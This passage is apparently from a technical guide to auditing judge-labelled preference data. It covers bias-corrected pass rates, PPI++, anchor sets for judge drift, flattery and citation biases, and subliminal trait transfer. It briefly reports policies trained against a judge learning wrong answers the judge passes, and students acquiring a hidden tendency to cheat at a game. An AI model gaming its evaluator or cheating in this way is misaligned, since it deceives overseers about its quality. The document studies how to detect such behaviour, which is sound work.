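| Drawn from the whole dataset at random (about 360 confident, 40 doubtful) | ±2.4 points | ±14 points |
| 200 from each group | ±2.5 points | ±6 points |
| 320 confident, 80 doubtful | ±2.2 points | ±10 points |

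The even split is useful for learning about the doubtful pairs themselves, and the same approach helps with small groups that matter, such as refusals. If refusals make up 5% of the dataset, a random sample of 400 contains only about 20 of them, which is too few to detect anything but a very high error rate.

The developer can change the sampling as results come in, as long as chance still decides which rows people check and the developer records each row's probability of being chosen. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines such an audit with the verdicts of several judges and lets the auditor look at the result at any time without invalidating it. Its estimates remained valid when all the judges were strongly biased, when the correlation between their errors rose from about 0.16 to 0.82, and when they all failed together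 on about 8% of the items. Poor judges can still make such an audit more expensive.

### Correcting a pass rate

Developers who collect pass/fail labels often want to know what share of the responses is good. The share that the judge passes is a biased estimate, because the judge fails some good responses and passes some bad ones, and these errors rarely cancel out.

Let $\theta$ be the true share of good responses, $q_1$ the judge's sensitivity (the share of good responses it passes) and $q_0$ its specificity (the share of bad responses it fails). The judge then passes

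$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0) = (1-q_0) + \theta\,(q_0+q_1-1)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, and that Lee and colleagues recommend for judges:

$$\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 60% of responses, the true share of good responses is $(0.6+0.7-1)/(0.9+0.7-1) = 50\%$. This matches the forward calculation. If 500 of 1,000 responses are good, the judge passes 450 good ones and 150 bad ones, or 60% of the total.

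This judge's pass rate is too high when fewer than 75% of the responses are good, and too low when more than 75% are. It also understates every improvement. If the true share of good responses rises from 50% to 60%, the pass rate rises only from 60% to 66%.

**The confidence interval.** All three numbers on the right-hand side are estimates. To combine their uncertainty, Lee and colleagues use the delta method, which asks how much $\theta$ moves when each input moves slightly. A small increase in $p$ changes $\theta$ by $1/(q_0+q_1-1)$ times as much. For $q_0$ the factor is $(1-\theta)/(q_0+q_1-1)$, and for $q_1$ it is $-\theta/(q_0+q_1-1)$. Squaring these factors, multiplying each by the variance of its input and adding them up gives

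$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of responses the judge marked, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of bad and good responses in the human-checked sample. The 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this on either side. For small samples, Lee and colleagues first add one success and one failure to the counts behind $q_0$ and $q_1$, and about two of each to those behind $p$. They also shift the centre of the interval slightly.

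With 10,000 judged responses and a human-checked sample of 200 good and 200 bad ones, the corrected estimate in the example is 50%, plus or minus 6.5 points. The raw pass rate would be 60%, plus or minus 1 point, a narrower interval that doesn't contain the true share. Lee and colleagues found the same in 10,000 simulated audits for each of 21 true values. The raw interval almost never contained the true share, except at a few values, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. The corrected intervals were also reliable on win rates from Chatbot Arena, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

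Checking passed and failed responses at different rates can distort the estimates of sensitivity and specificity unless the checked responses are weighted. Suppose people check 200 responses that the judge passed and 200 that it failed. In the example, they would find 150 good responses among the passes and 25 among the fails. Without weights, sensitivity comes out at $150/175 = 0.86$ and specificity at $175/225 = 0.78$, and the "corrected" share of good responses is 59.5%, almost the same as the raw 60%. The judge passed 600 of every 1,000 responses and failed 400, so each checked pass should count for three responses and each checked fail for two. These weights bring sensitivity and specificity back to 0.9 and 0.7.

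### When the correction goes out of date

Measuring sensitivity and specificity only once and reusing them in later rounds would save a lot of human work, but it can produce false improvements in this kind of dataset. Suppose the next policy is no better than the last, with 50% of its responses good, but its bad responses are more convincing, so the judge's specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.6. The judge now passes $0.45 + 0.20 = 65\%$ of responses. Correcting this with the old values gives $(0.65+0.7-1)/0.6 = 58.3\%$, so the developer reports an improvement of more than eight points when the true rate is still 50%.

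Training a model against a judge pushes the model toward wrong answers that the judge passes. By the end of Zhou's experiment, the training judge passed 94% of the answers when only about 20% were correct, so it must have caught fewer than one in ten of the wrong answers.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, works out how large the resulting error is. If $\Delta q_1$ and $\Delta q_0$ are the changes in sensitivity and specificity since people labelled the sample, the old correction is off by

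$$\frac{\theta\,\Delta q_1 - (1-\theta)\,\Delta q_0}{J}, \qquad J = q_0+q_1-1$$

where $J$ is Youden's J for the old sample. In the example this is $0.5 \times 0.1 / 0.6$, or 8.3 points. If $J$ had been 0.3, the same change in specificity would have caused an error of 16.7 points.

Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ with every corrected figure, because dividing by a small $J$ magnifies every other error. $J$ also summarizes a judge's accuracy better than plain agreement does. If 95% of the responses are good, a judge that passes every response agrees with people 95% of the time, but its $J$ is zero.

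To see how badly reuse can go wrong, Fiedler compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with known answers. Two judges read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the right option. A randomly chosen third of the questions served as the checked sample. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points:

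| Subject and judge | True lead | Raw verdicts | Corrected, reusing Qwen's error rates | Corrected, with separate error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the reused correction put it 33 points behind (95% interval: 19 to 49). The uncorrected verdicts had a smaller error. Using separate error rates removed most of the bias, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53, too wide to show which model was better.

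The judges' sensitivity differed more between the two models than their specificity did, although Fiedler emphasizes their low specificity on Gemma's biology answers. Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Its $J$ was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, and the interval for Gemma included zero. A developer who had calculated $J$ for both models would have known not to trust the comparison between them.

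The mathematics result is more worrying because there was less warning. The interval for the difference in $J$ included zero for both judges, so the error rates could have been the same for both models. Reusing them still produced a confident lead for the wrong model. Fiedler therefore treats a small difference in $J$ as necessary for reuse but not sufficient. Successive versions of one policy may resemble each other more than Gemma and Qwen do, but a developer can only find out by labelling responses from the new version, which uses up most of the savings from reuse.

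### Prediction-powered inference

If people label a new sample every round anyway, there is a more efficient way to use the labels. *Prediction-powered inference* takes the judge's pass rate on all the responses and adds the average difference between the human and the judge's labels on the checked ones:

$$\hat\theta = \hat p_{\text{all}} + (\bar Z_{\text{checked}} - \hat p_{\text{checked}})$$

where $\bar Z_{\text{checked}}$ is the share of checked responses that people call good. In the example with the more convincing policy, the judge passes 65% of all responses. On a new random sample it again passes about 65%, and people accept 50%. The estimate is $65 + (50-65) = 50\%$, which is correct, and the developer never had to know the sensitivity or the specificity.

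A refinement called PPI++ controls how much weight the judge gets:

$$\hat\theta = \bar Z_{\text{checked}} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{all}} - \hat p_{\text{checked}})$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the formula above, and $\lambda = 0$ gives the average of the human labels alone. The best $\lambda$ is close to $\theta(1-\theta)J/[p(1-p)]$, so a judge that carries no information ($J = 0$) gets no weight. This is why PPI++ doesn't break down at low $J$ as the Rogan-Gladen correction does.

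The margins below assume 10,000 judged responses, half of them good, and 400 human labels:

| Method | Sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7 | Both 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.9 points | ±4.9 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±6.5 points | ±2.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.4 points | ±2.4 points |
| PPI++ | ±3.9 points | ±2.3 points |

With the weaker judge, the Rogan-Gladen correction is less precise than using the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues show that this is common. When half the responses are good and sensitivity equals specificity, both must exceed about 0.85 for the correction to be more precise than the human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. On AlpacaEval, an easier task, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge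 Evaluation* (2026) proves that, with large samples, prediction-powered inference always has smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction.

Lee and colleagues still prefer Rogan-Gladen, and Fiedler prefers PPI++. They agree on the mathematics but worry about different changes. Lee and colleagues have in mind a checked sample that stays fixed while the share of good responses changes, with the judge's error rates staying the same. Fiedler is worried about the error rates changing. In the table below the true share is always 50%, and the first row assumes that 70% of the responses in the old sample were good:

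| What changed since people labelled the sample | Rogan-Gladen | Prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|
| The share of good responses fell from 70% to 50% | 50% | 58% |
| Specificity fell from 0.7 to 0.6 | 58.3% | 55% |
| Nothing, because the sample is new | 50% | 50% |

Fiedler also shows that adjusting $\lambda$ so that PPI++ can reuse an old sample under Lee and colleagues' assumption turns PPI++ into exactly the Rogan-Gladen formula. The magnified errors therefore come from reusing the sample, and switching formulas won't remove them.

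In a growing dataset, both kinds of change happen in every round, so the sensible default is to draw a new random sample each round and analyse it with PPI++. The Rogan-Gladen correction is useful when the same judge has marked another batch from the same policy and only the mix of good and bad responses is likely to differ.

PPI++ can still give inaccurate estimates when the judge is very bad. In Fiedler's biology comparison with Mistral Large, it put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7. The direction is right, but the true lead of 4.8 points lies outside the interval. With $J$ near zero, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the human-checked questions, and that third of the benchmark may have been unrepresentative by chance.

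### Getting more out of a few hundred labels

The methods so far estimate how many labels are wrong, but not which ones. Two papers from June 2026, which share several authors, propose ways to identify the individual verdicts that people would reject.

*AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) starts from a small set of verdicts that people have confirmed. For each comparison, it subtracts a reward model's internal representation of the losing response from that of the winning one. A small network learns to predict from the resulting list of numbers whether people would agree with the judge. AURA adjusts each prediction according to similar comparisons, and passes evidence from comparisons it treats as reliable to uncertain ones that resemble them. It sends some of the remaining uncertain cases to people, adds their answers and repeats the process until the predictions settle. Finally, it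 reverses the verdicts that it predicts people would reject.

On 2,949 coding comparisons judged by GPT-5.4, this raised agreement with people from 63.9% to 67.2%, using about 101 human labels. Four standard classifiers with 590 labels all ended up below the original 63.9%. Correcting 101 random comparisons by hand would have raised agreement by about 1.2 points. For the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B, agreement rose from 53.7% to 77.7% with about 279 labels, although individual runs differed by up to 9.8 points. Reward models learn from preference data, so some of the improvement may come from AURA's reward model rather than from the new labels.

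AURA is also fragile. In a test with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the full method raised agreement from 63.6% to 66.9%. Without the step that passes evidence between comparisons, it reversed more than 2,000 verdicts, and agreement fell to 53.4% or lower. Choosing the human checks at random lowered agreement by only half a point. The paper's convergence proof offers limited reassurance, because it shows that the predictions stabilize, not that they are correct. It also assumes that changes shrink from one iteration to the next, apart from small disturbances, which is most of what the proof is meant to establish.

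*Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where people have confirmed some good verdicts but nobody has recorded the bad ones. The confirmed verdicts are the "positive" examples, and everything else is unlabelled. The method again uses a reward model, representing each comparison by the direction from the losing response to the winning one. It then matches unlabelled comparisons to the confirmed ones with the most similar directions, using partial optimal transport, which can leave some comparisons unmatched. Finally, it reverses the verdicts on comparisons that match poorly.

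The theory behind it makes three strong assumptions. Improvements that people like must all point in roughly the same direction, the judge's mistakes must point clearly elsewhere, and superficial features such as length must be almost unrelated to the direction of quality. The first is doubtful because an explanation of the sea and a piece of code may not improve in the same way, and the paper lists the single direction as a limitation. The third is also doubtful, since Fein and colleagues found that reward models have their own biases involving length and hedging.

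The results were mixed. With Mistral 7B as the judge, agreement with people rose for all six types of question, by 8 to 26 points. With Qwen2.5-7B, it rose for four types and fell slightly for two. With Llemma 7B, a mathematics model, it rose by about three points for two types and fell by 12 points for a third. The largest gain, from 37.6% to 63.5% with Mistral, is less impressive than it looks, because reversing all of Mistral's original verdicts on those comparisons would have given 62.4%.

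Both methods are better for choosing which rows people should read next than for relabelling a dataset unsupervised, and neither replaces the random sample. AURA picks unusual rows for people to check, so their error rate is not a direct estimate of the error rate in the rest. Testing whether its reversals helped also requires separate, randomly drawn labels.

### An anchor set for judge updates

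When the pass rate changes between rounds, either the policy or the judge may have changed. An *anchor set* helps to tell which. It is a fixed collection of human-labelled responses that the pipeline never trains on and the current judge marks again at every update. Because the responses stay the same, the judge has changed if its verdicts shift by more than its usual noise.

Suppose the anchor set has 200 good and 200 bad responses. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 240 of them. If an updated judge passes 260 and the extra 20 are all bad, its specificity has fallen to 0.6. The developer should then measure the updated judge's error rates before comparing its labels with the old ones.

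A provider can change a judge without notice, so the pipeline should also mark some anchors between planned updates. Frequent checks make false alarms more likely, though. An ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate, repeated on 20 independent batches, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) found that a common method, which retests a rolling window whenever new data arrive, raised false alarms in 75% of cases where nothing had changed.

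Li's alternative uses two monitors that place bets with imaginary money, each starting with one unit. One repeatedly bets that the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels has grown, and the other bets that it has shrunk. If the judge hasn't changed, no betting strategy makes money on average, and each monitor has at most a one in 40 chance of ever reaching 40 units. Raising an alarm when either monitor reaches 40 units therefore gives a total false-alarm rate of at most 5%, however often anyone checks.

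A parallel monitor watches the scores of new outputs. If only this monitor raises an alarm, Li's rule attributes the change to the system that produced the outputs. If the anchors raise an alarm first, or within a set number of items afterwards, the rule attributes the change to the judge. The anchors need to be marked often enough to raise their alarm within that limit, because a judge that suddenly becomes stricter also lowers the scores of new outputs. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with 3.5 Flash, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system. With a stricter judging prompt, it was right in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 when the task was summarisation.

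The average score on the anchors isn't enough, though. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* describes three updates of open models that judged research proposals, and what to do in each kind of case:

| What the new judge does to the anchors | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts all scores by a similar amount | Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations | Recalibrate the scores |
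| Changes the order of the responses | Part of every update tested, on top of any change in the average | Judge the old rows again |
| Gives nearly everything the same score | Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals one score | Don't use the new judge |

The Mistral judge still wrote sensible explanations that were specific to each proposal, so someone reading a few of them wouldn't have noticed the problem. It worked normally on code reviews, so the anchors have to come from the same kind of task as the dataset. The paper proposes a check with about 200 judge calls before a new version of the judge labels anything important.

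The anchors should also be ordinary rows. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on a specially constructed anchor set, but by only 0.11 on a wider pool of proposals, a difference that could have been due to chance.

An anchor set can't detect a policy that has learned to fool an unchanged judge. In the earlier example, the judge's specificity fell to 0.6 only on the new policy's responses. The judge would still pass 240 of the 400 anchors, so the rise in the pass rate from 60% to 65% would look like real progress. Only human labels on the new responses would show that it wasn't. Some of these labelled responses can then be added to the anchor set as a separate, dated group, so that it includes mistakes the policy still makes.

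## Finding unwanted traits that the labels reward

A policy can learn to open each answer with "Great question!" even if every label in its dataset is correct, because the better responses may also flatter more often. To catch such a trait, an auditor has to look at what the winning responses have in common.

### Counting a known trait

The simplest test is a count. This invented dataset has 1,000 pairs, and the trait is a flattering first sentence:

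| | Rejected response has it | Rejected response lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response has it | 120 | 240 |
| Chosen response lacks it | 160 | 480 |

Only the 400 pairs in which the two responses differ show whether flattery tends to win. If it had nothing to do with winning, each of those pairs would be equally likely to go either way. The chosen-only count would then be about 200, with a standard deviation of 10. With $c$ for the chosen-only count and $r$ for the rejected-only count, the distance from that expectation in standard deviations is

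$$\frac{c-r}{\sqrt{c+r}} = \frac{240-160}{\sqrt{400}} = 4$$

The flattering response wins in 240 of the 400 pairs, or 60%, give or take five points. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in about one of every 16,000 datasets. At the start of DPO training, those 240 pairs push the model toward flattery and the other 160 push it away.

If the pipeline stores several pairs per prompt, the auditor should use only one pair from each prompt for this test. Pairs that share a prompt tend to be similar, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent pairs.

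### One count, two possible causes

The surplus of 80 pairs doesn't show that the judge likes flattery. To find out, the auditor can have people rate both responses with the first sentence removed, and then divide the 400 pairs by quality. Two very different judges could have produced the same total:

| Apart from its opening, the flattering response is | Judge A: pairs | Judge A: flattering response wins | Judge B: pairs | Judge B: flattering response wins |
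|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 200 | 180 (90%) | 150 | 144 (96%) |
| About equal | 100 | 50 (50%) | 100 | 66 (66%) |
| Worse | 100 | 10 (10%) | 150 | 30 (20%) |
| Total | 400 | 240 | 400 | 240 |

Judge A neither rewards nor penalizes flattery. Its surplus arises because this policy flatters more often when it writes well, much like the planted link in *Alignment Tampering*. Judge B's policy flatters equally often in good and bad answers, but the judge gives flattery a bonus. Replacing the judge would therefore reduce the surplus in B's case but not in A's.

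An accuracy check would barely distinguish the two judges, because judge A is right on 90% of the 300 pairs with a clearly better response and judge B on 88%. The 100 equal pairs are much more informative, although the margin of error on them is still about 10 points.

The quality ratings have to come from outside the pipeline. If judge B supplied them, it would rate the flattering responses as better, and the comparison would no longer show the bonus that judge B gives to flattery.

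### Several traits at once

Long answers usually contain more citations, headings and caveats than short ones. Counting wins separately for each trait might therefore suggest that the judge rewards all four when it rewards only one. Using only pairs whose answers match on every other trait soon leaves too few pairs. A regression uses every pair and estimates the effect of each trait with the others held constant.

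Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, did this for answers to scientific questions. They used a mixed-effects model, which in simplified form is

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\Delta_1 + \dots + \beta_k\Delta_k + u$$

Each $\Delta$ is the difference between responses A and B in one trait, and each $\beta$ is the average effect of that trait. The term $u$ varies between groups of pairs, such as pairs from the same two models or on the same subject. Without $u$, if a strong model cites many papers, its wins would seem to come from the citations.

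The citation traits included the number of citations and the diversity of sources. Diversity was the entropy of the citations across sources, so four papers cited once each score 2 and one paper cited four times scores 0. The analysis also controlled for length and for how much of a response's content was missing from the other response.

The SciArena dataset has 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers, and ResearchQA has 169 comparisons by annotators with PhD-level expertise. Four language models judged the same pairs in both orders. The table shows the change in a response's chance of winning, in percentage points, when the difference in a trait between the two responses rises by one standard deviation. A dash means no statistically clear effect.

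| Trait | People | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 30B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity of sources, SciArena | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| Number of citations, SciArena | −3.5 | −2.1 | – | – | −12.8 |
| Diversity of sources, ResearchQA | +11.7 | +7.8 | +8.8 | – | – |
| Citations that don't match the reference list, ResearchQA | −10.1 | – | – | – | – |
| Length, ResearchQA | +21.4 | +9.1 | +11.2 | +5.9 | – |

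The judges differ from people and from each other. A dataset labelled by Skywork would strongly discourage citations, while one labelled by Gemma would hardly affect their number. No judge clearly penalised citations that don't match the reference list, which the model may have invented. A single rate of agreement with people would not show any of this.

The ResearchQA figures should be read with caution because they come from so few comparisons, all between the same two models. A trait typical of the better model can appear to influence people's choices when they actually preferred that model for its other strengths. This may partly explain why length has such a large effect on the human choices in ResearchQA, when it had no clear effect on them in SciArena.

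Hou and colleagues stress that these are correlations. To test what the judges react to, they also damaged the reference list of one response and left its text alone. Replacing the publication years with wrong ones or scrambling the words in the titles made every judge less likely to choose that response, by 6 to 20 points. Wrong past years reduced that likelihood more than future years did, although a future year is obviously impossible. The judges had no access to the sources, so they may have reacted more to how the references looked than to whether they were valid.

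Editing a response shows which traits affect the judge's decision, while the counts also pick up traits that are only correlated with winning.

### Searching for traits that nobody suspects

Counts and regressions need a list of traits. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, extend such a list automatically. Their method uses the judge under examination and a stronger "teacher" model, in most experiments Qwen2.5-72B:

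1. Start with seven known biases, such as a preference for long answers.
2. For each pair in a dataset with known winners, the teacher rewrites the losing response so that it appeals to one of these biases, while trying to keep its answer the same.
3. The judge compares each pair and explains its verdict. The method keeps the cases it gets wrong.
4. The judge elaborates on its mistaken explanation, which is meant to bring out more of the reasoning behind the mistake.
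5. The teacher reads these explanations, names the biases they suggest, and merges the ones that overlap.
6. For each new candidate, the teacher rewrites the wrong answers in JudgeBench, a test with objectively correct answers. If the judge now makes more mistakes than it did on the originals, the bias joins the list.
7. The process repeats with the longer list, up to four times.

Across seven small open models, it found between 14 and 48 biases per judge. These included preferences for new or unusual information, whatever its quality, and for answers that copy a source's wording over equally good ones that don't. The rewritten answers raised the judges' error rates by 6.9 points on average, and for Llama 3.1 8B from 41.7% to 52.5%.

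The reported number of biases is probably too high, because Step 6 accepts any increase in errors, however small. A rewrite that changed which pairs the judge got wrong, without raising its error rate on average, would still pass about half the time. This matters most for a judge whose accuracy is close to chance, and the longest list, with 48 biases, came from a model that was wrong on 48.6% of the original pairs. A developer who uses the method should require a statistically significant increase and confirm it on pairs not used in the selection.

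Length also explains more than Lai and colleagues suggest. On RewardBench, the rewrites raised Llama's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but the rate was only 27.9% after the researchers cut the rewritten answers back to their original length. Cutting an answer short also damages it and may remove the biased passage, so the test doesn't show how much of the effect came from length. The teacher may also have accidentally corrected some wrong answers, but this problem seems minor, because the share of losing responses that matched the winner's answer rose only from 6.6% to 8.5%.

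Some of the biases carry over to other judges. The team built a harder test, JudgeBench-Pro, from ten biases found in the smallest model. GPT-4o was wrong on 74.7% of its pairs and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 on 20.4%. These figures overstate ordinary error rates, because the test contains only pairs that another model, Qwen3-32B, had already misjudged in both orders.

In a further experiment, the team rewrote the rejected responses in UltraFeedback to show the biases and used DPO to train two models on the modified dataset. The models' error rates as judges fell slightly, from 14.3% to 13.3% and from 21.5% to 20.3%. Training on the original UltraFeedback instead raised the error rates to 20.6% and 23.2%.

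BiasScope lists what can mislead a judge, which isn't the same as what a particular dataset rewards. A bias matters little if the trait it favors rarely appears in the stored pairs, so the auditor should count how often the trait behind each listed bias appears in the dataset.

The lists of biases grew little after the first few rounds, but that only means the search had used up the data it was given, not that it had found every bias. In a separate test with Mistral 7B, the search found 12 biases in a quarter of the dataset and 27 in the whole dataset.

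Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, offer a way to estimate what a search has missed. They looked for written criteria that predict human choices, such as which stories get upvotes and which code changes get accepted. If the last round of the search improved the predictions by $G$, and a share $\mu$ of its proposals were new, then the criteria still missing should add at most about

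$$G \cdot \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

If 5 of the last 50 proposals were new and that round improved predictions by 0.9 points, about 0.1 points of improvement remain. This estimate assumes that searches tend to find the most useful criteria first, so it needs an allowance for a rare trait with a large effect.

They also planted traits to see whether their checks worked. In one case, they added a footnote mark to 55% of the winning jokes and 15% of the losing ones. The checks found all the planted traits. This precaution takes little effort and is useful in any audit, because a check that misses a planted trait would probably miss a real one that the labels reward as strongly.

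### Putting a dataset's preferences into words

Another approach is to look for rules that would explain the labels on the stored pairs. Bai and colleagues wrote principles and had a model use them to produce labels. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) reverses this by having a language model read labelled pairs and propose principles, such as "prefer the response with a warm opening". The method then groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group, tests how well each one explains the labels, and drops those that do badly.

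It checks the result by giving the surviving principles to a language model, which labels the pairs again. The score is the share of new labels that match the originals. The auditor should compare this with the score of the same model without any principles. A model that already shares the judge's preferences could reproduce 75% of the labels without the principles, and if it also scored 75% with them, they would not help explain the labels.

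The second approach uses a *sparse autoencoder* to find patterns, so it doesn't rely on a model noticing them by reading. This is a network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into a long list of features, of which only a few are active for any one text. Each feature should stand for a single recognisable property (*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, 2025). A tool called HypotheSAEs keeps the features that best predict the labels, then has a language model describe what the texts with each feature have in common. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva and colleagues, 2025) applies sparse autoencoders to preference data and checks the feature descriptions by testing how well they predict the judgments.

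The interpretable reward model has the autoencoder built in, so an auditor can trace a score to a small number of features. The auditor can then see directly whether, for example, the feature for flattery contributes to the scores of thousands of chosen responses.

With either approach, a description can sound convincing and measure something else. Spangher and colleagues turned 89 descriptions into measurements and checked each by hand, looking at eight texts in which the measurement found the property and six in which it didn't. A measurement passed if at least six of the eight had the property and at most one of the six did. Only 47 passed. These are some of the failures:

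| Description | What the measurement picked up |
|---|---|
| The joke uses a move that regular readers would find cheap | 99% of all jokes |
| The paper overturns an accepted belief | Any use of the word "surprising" |
| The comment quotes the proposed rule | Any long quotation, and file numbers |
| The joke leaves out its punchline for the reader to complete | Posts whose main text was missing from the data |

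Fourteen texts per description take a few minutes to read, so there is little excuse for skipping this check.

In creative writing and peer review, written criteria missed 34–39% of what a model trained on the full texts could predict about human preferences. A judge that follows a rubric may be easier to describe, but an auditor still can't assume that a list of correct principles is complete.

### Reading rows by hand

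Someone should read the actual rows, because the automatic description made the posts with missing punchlines sound like a style of humour when the data was broken.

Reading a random sample reliably finds only common faults. Sixty random rows have a 95% chance of including a fault that affects 5% of the dataset, but only a 45% chance of including one that affects 1%. Processing faults tend to cluster, so it is better to read some rows from every prompt source, policy version and judge version.

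The auditor can also select the rows that the known traits fail to explain. Spangher and colleagues compared a model that reads the full text with one that sees only scores on written criteria. They then read texts on which the first model did much better, alongside similar texts on which both did well. They examined winners and losers separately, because the same property often explained mistakes on both but in opposite directions, and would have cancelled out if the two groups were combined. For a dataset of verdicts, the auditor could compare a small reward model with a regression on the known traits in the same way.

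Their audits of the source data found several faults that checking labels against a rubric could easily miss:

- In a set of programming solutions, the label recorded whether a solution used the same approach as the official one. Two thirds of the positive examples were near-copies of the official solution, so a model could score well by detecting copies. Without them, its score (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.686 to 0.568.
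- In a mathematics project, a bot wrote "Merged by Bors" into the titles of accepted contributions. The title alone then predicted acceptance with a score of 0.978.
- In the same project, 504 of 985 rejected contributions had closed without any review. Nobody had judged them to be bad.

All three could occur in an automated pipeline. For example, a script could leave a marker in the text of responses that passed, or record a response as failed because the call to the judge timed out.

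### Tracing a trait to its source

Once the auditor has found a trait, the provenance record can show where it comes from. The method is to repeat the count for each prompt source, policy version and judge version. In the invented dataset, the 400 pairs might divide like this:

| Prompt source | Only the chosen response flatters | Only the rejected one does | Flattering response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
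| Logged user requests | 150 | 145 | 51% |
| Generated prompts | 90 | 15 | 86% |

The generated prompts supply 75 of the 80 surplus pairs. They aren't necessarily the cause, because a new judge may have labelled all of them. Having the old judge relabel those 105 pairs can separate the two explanations. If it prefers the flattering response just as often, the change of judge isn't responsible, and the next step is to check which policy version wrote the responses.

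Published datasets can make unwanted traits easier to find by including breakdowns of their data. *TOUMAII* (2026), a dataset of 4.5 million preference pairs for models that call software tools, gives the number of pairs by source and by the model that generated them, along with the kinds of mistake in each model's rejected responses. Readers can then see whether one model supplied most instances of a certain mistake. If so, training might teach the policy to avoid that model's style as well as the mistake.

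**Data attribution** works in the other direction, from the trained model's behaviour back to the rows. Let $f$ measure the behaviour, for instance the log-probability that the policy opens an answer with "Great question!" One small DPO training step on a single pair changes it by approximately

$$\eta\,\beta\,w\;\nabla f \cdot \big(\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

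where $\eta$ is the step size, $w$ is the weight that DPO gives the pair, and $\nabla$ is the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises a quantity fastest. A pair gets a high value if favouring its chosen response over its rejected one also makes the flattering opening more likely. Adding up the values by prompt source or judge version shows which group contributed most.

This is an approximation for one training step, and training takes thousands of steps. The direct test is to retrain without the suspected group and see whether the trait weakens. This takes one training run, or several, since results vary somewhat between runs. The test can also be misleading if another group produces the same trait, because removing only one of them may change very little.

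### Traits that no row shows

The attribution formula doesn't require a row to contain the trait. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated an extreme case. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment, a "teacher" model was given an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and then continued sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats too. *Mechanist* (2026) notes that the standard procedure first removes badly formatted examples and any with a possible link to the trait. Someone reading the remaining rows would see only numbers.

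The original finding held only when teacher and student shared a base model. Later results conflict on how strict this condition is. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that preferences for three animals did not transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 combinations. Those combinations included models of different sizes, two generations of Qwen, and models from separate developers with similar tokenizers (the component that splits text into units). Similar tokenizers or a common model family may be enough for transfer, which would fit both results, but neither experiment settles this.

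The mechanism is partly understood. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the transfer depends on a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would have written different things. Hiding these positions during training mostly removes the transfer. The same paper cites evidence that the teacher's instruction acts much like adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar vector. The steering-vector study found that traits such a vector can't produce don't transfer.

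That account doesn't cover every case. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student trained on unrelated data got better at counting letters, reaching 59.8% accuracy, while the best vector gave only 48.8%. Other students, trained on numbers alone, picked up a hidden tendency to cheat at a game and tried to cheat in 58.3% of episodes. Students can also pick up related traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gave teachers a preference for one of 30 colours and found that students often came to prefer related colours too.

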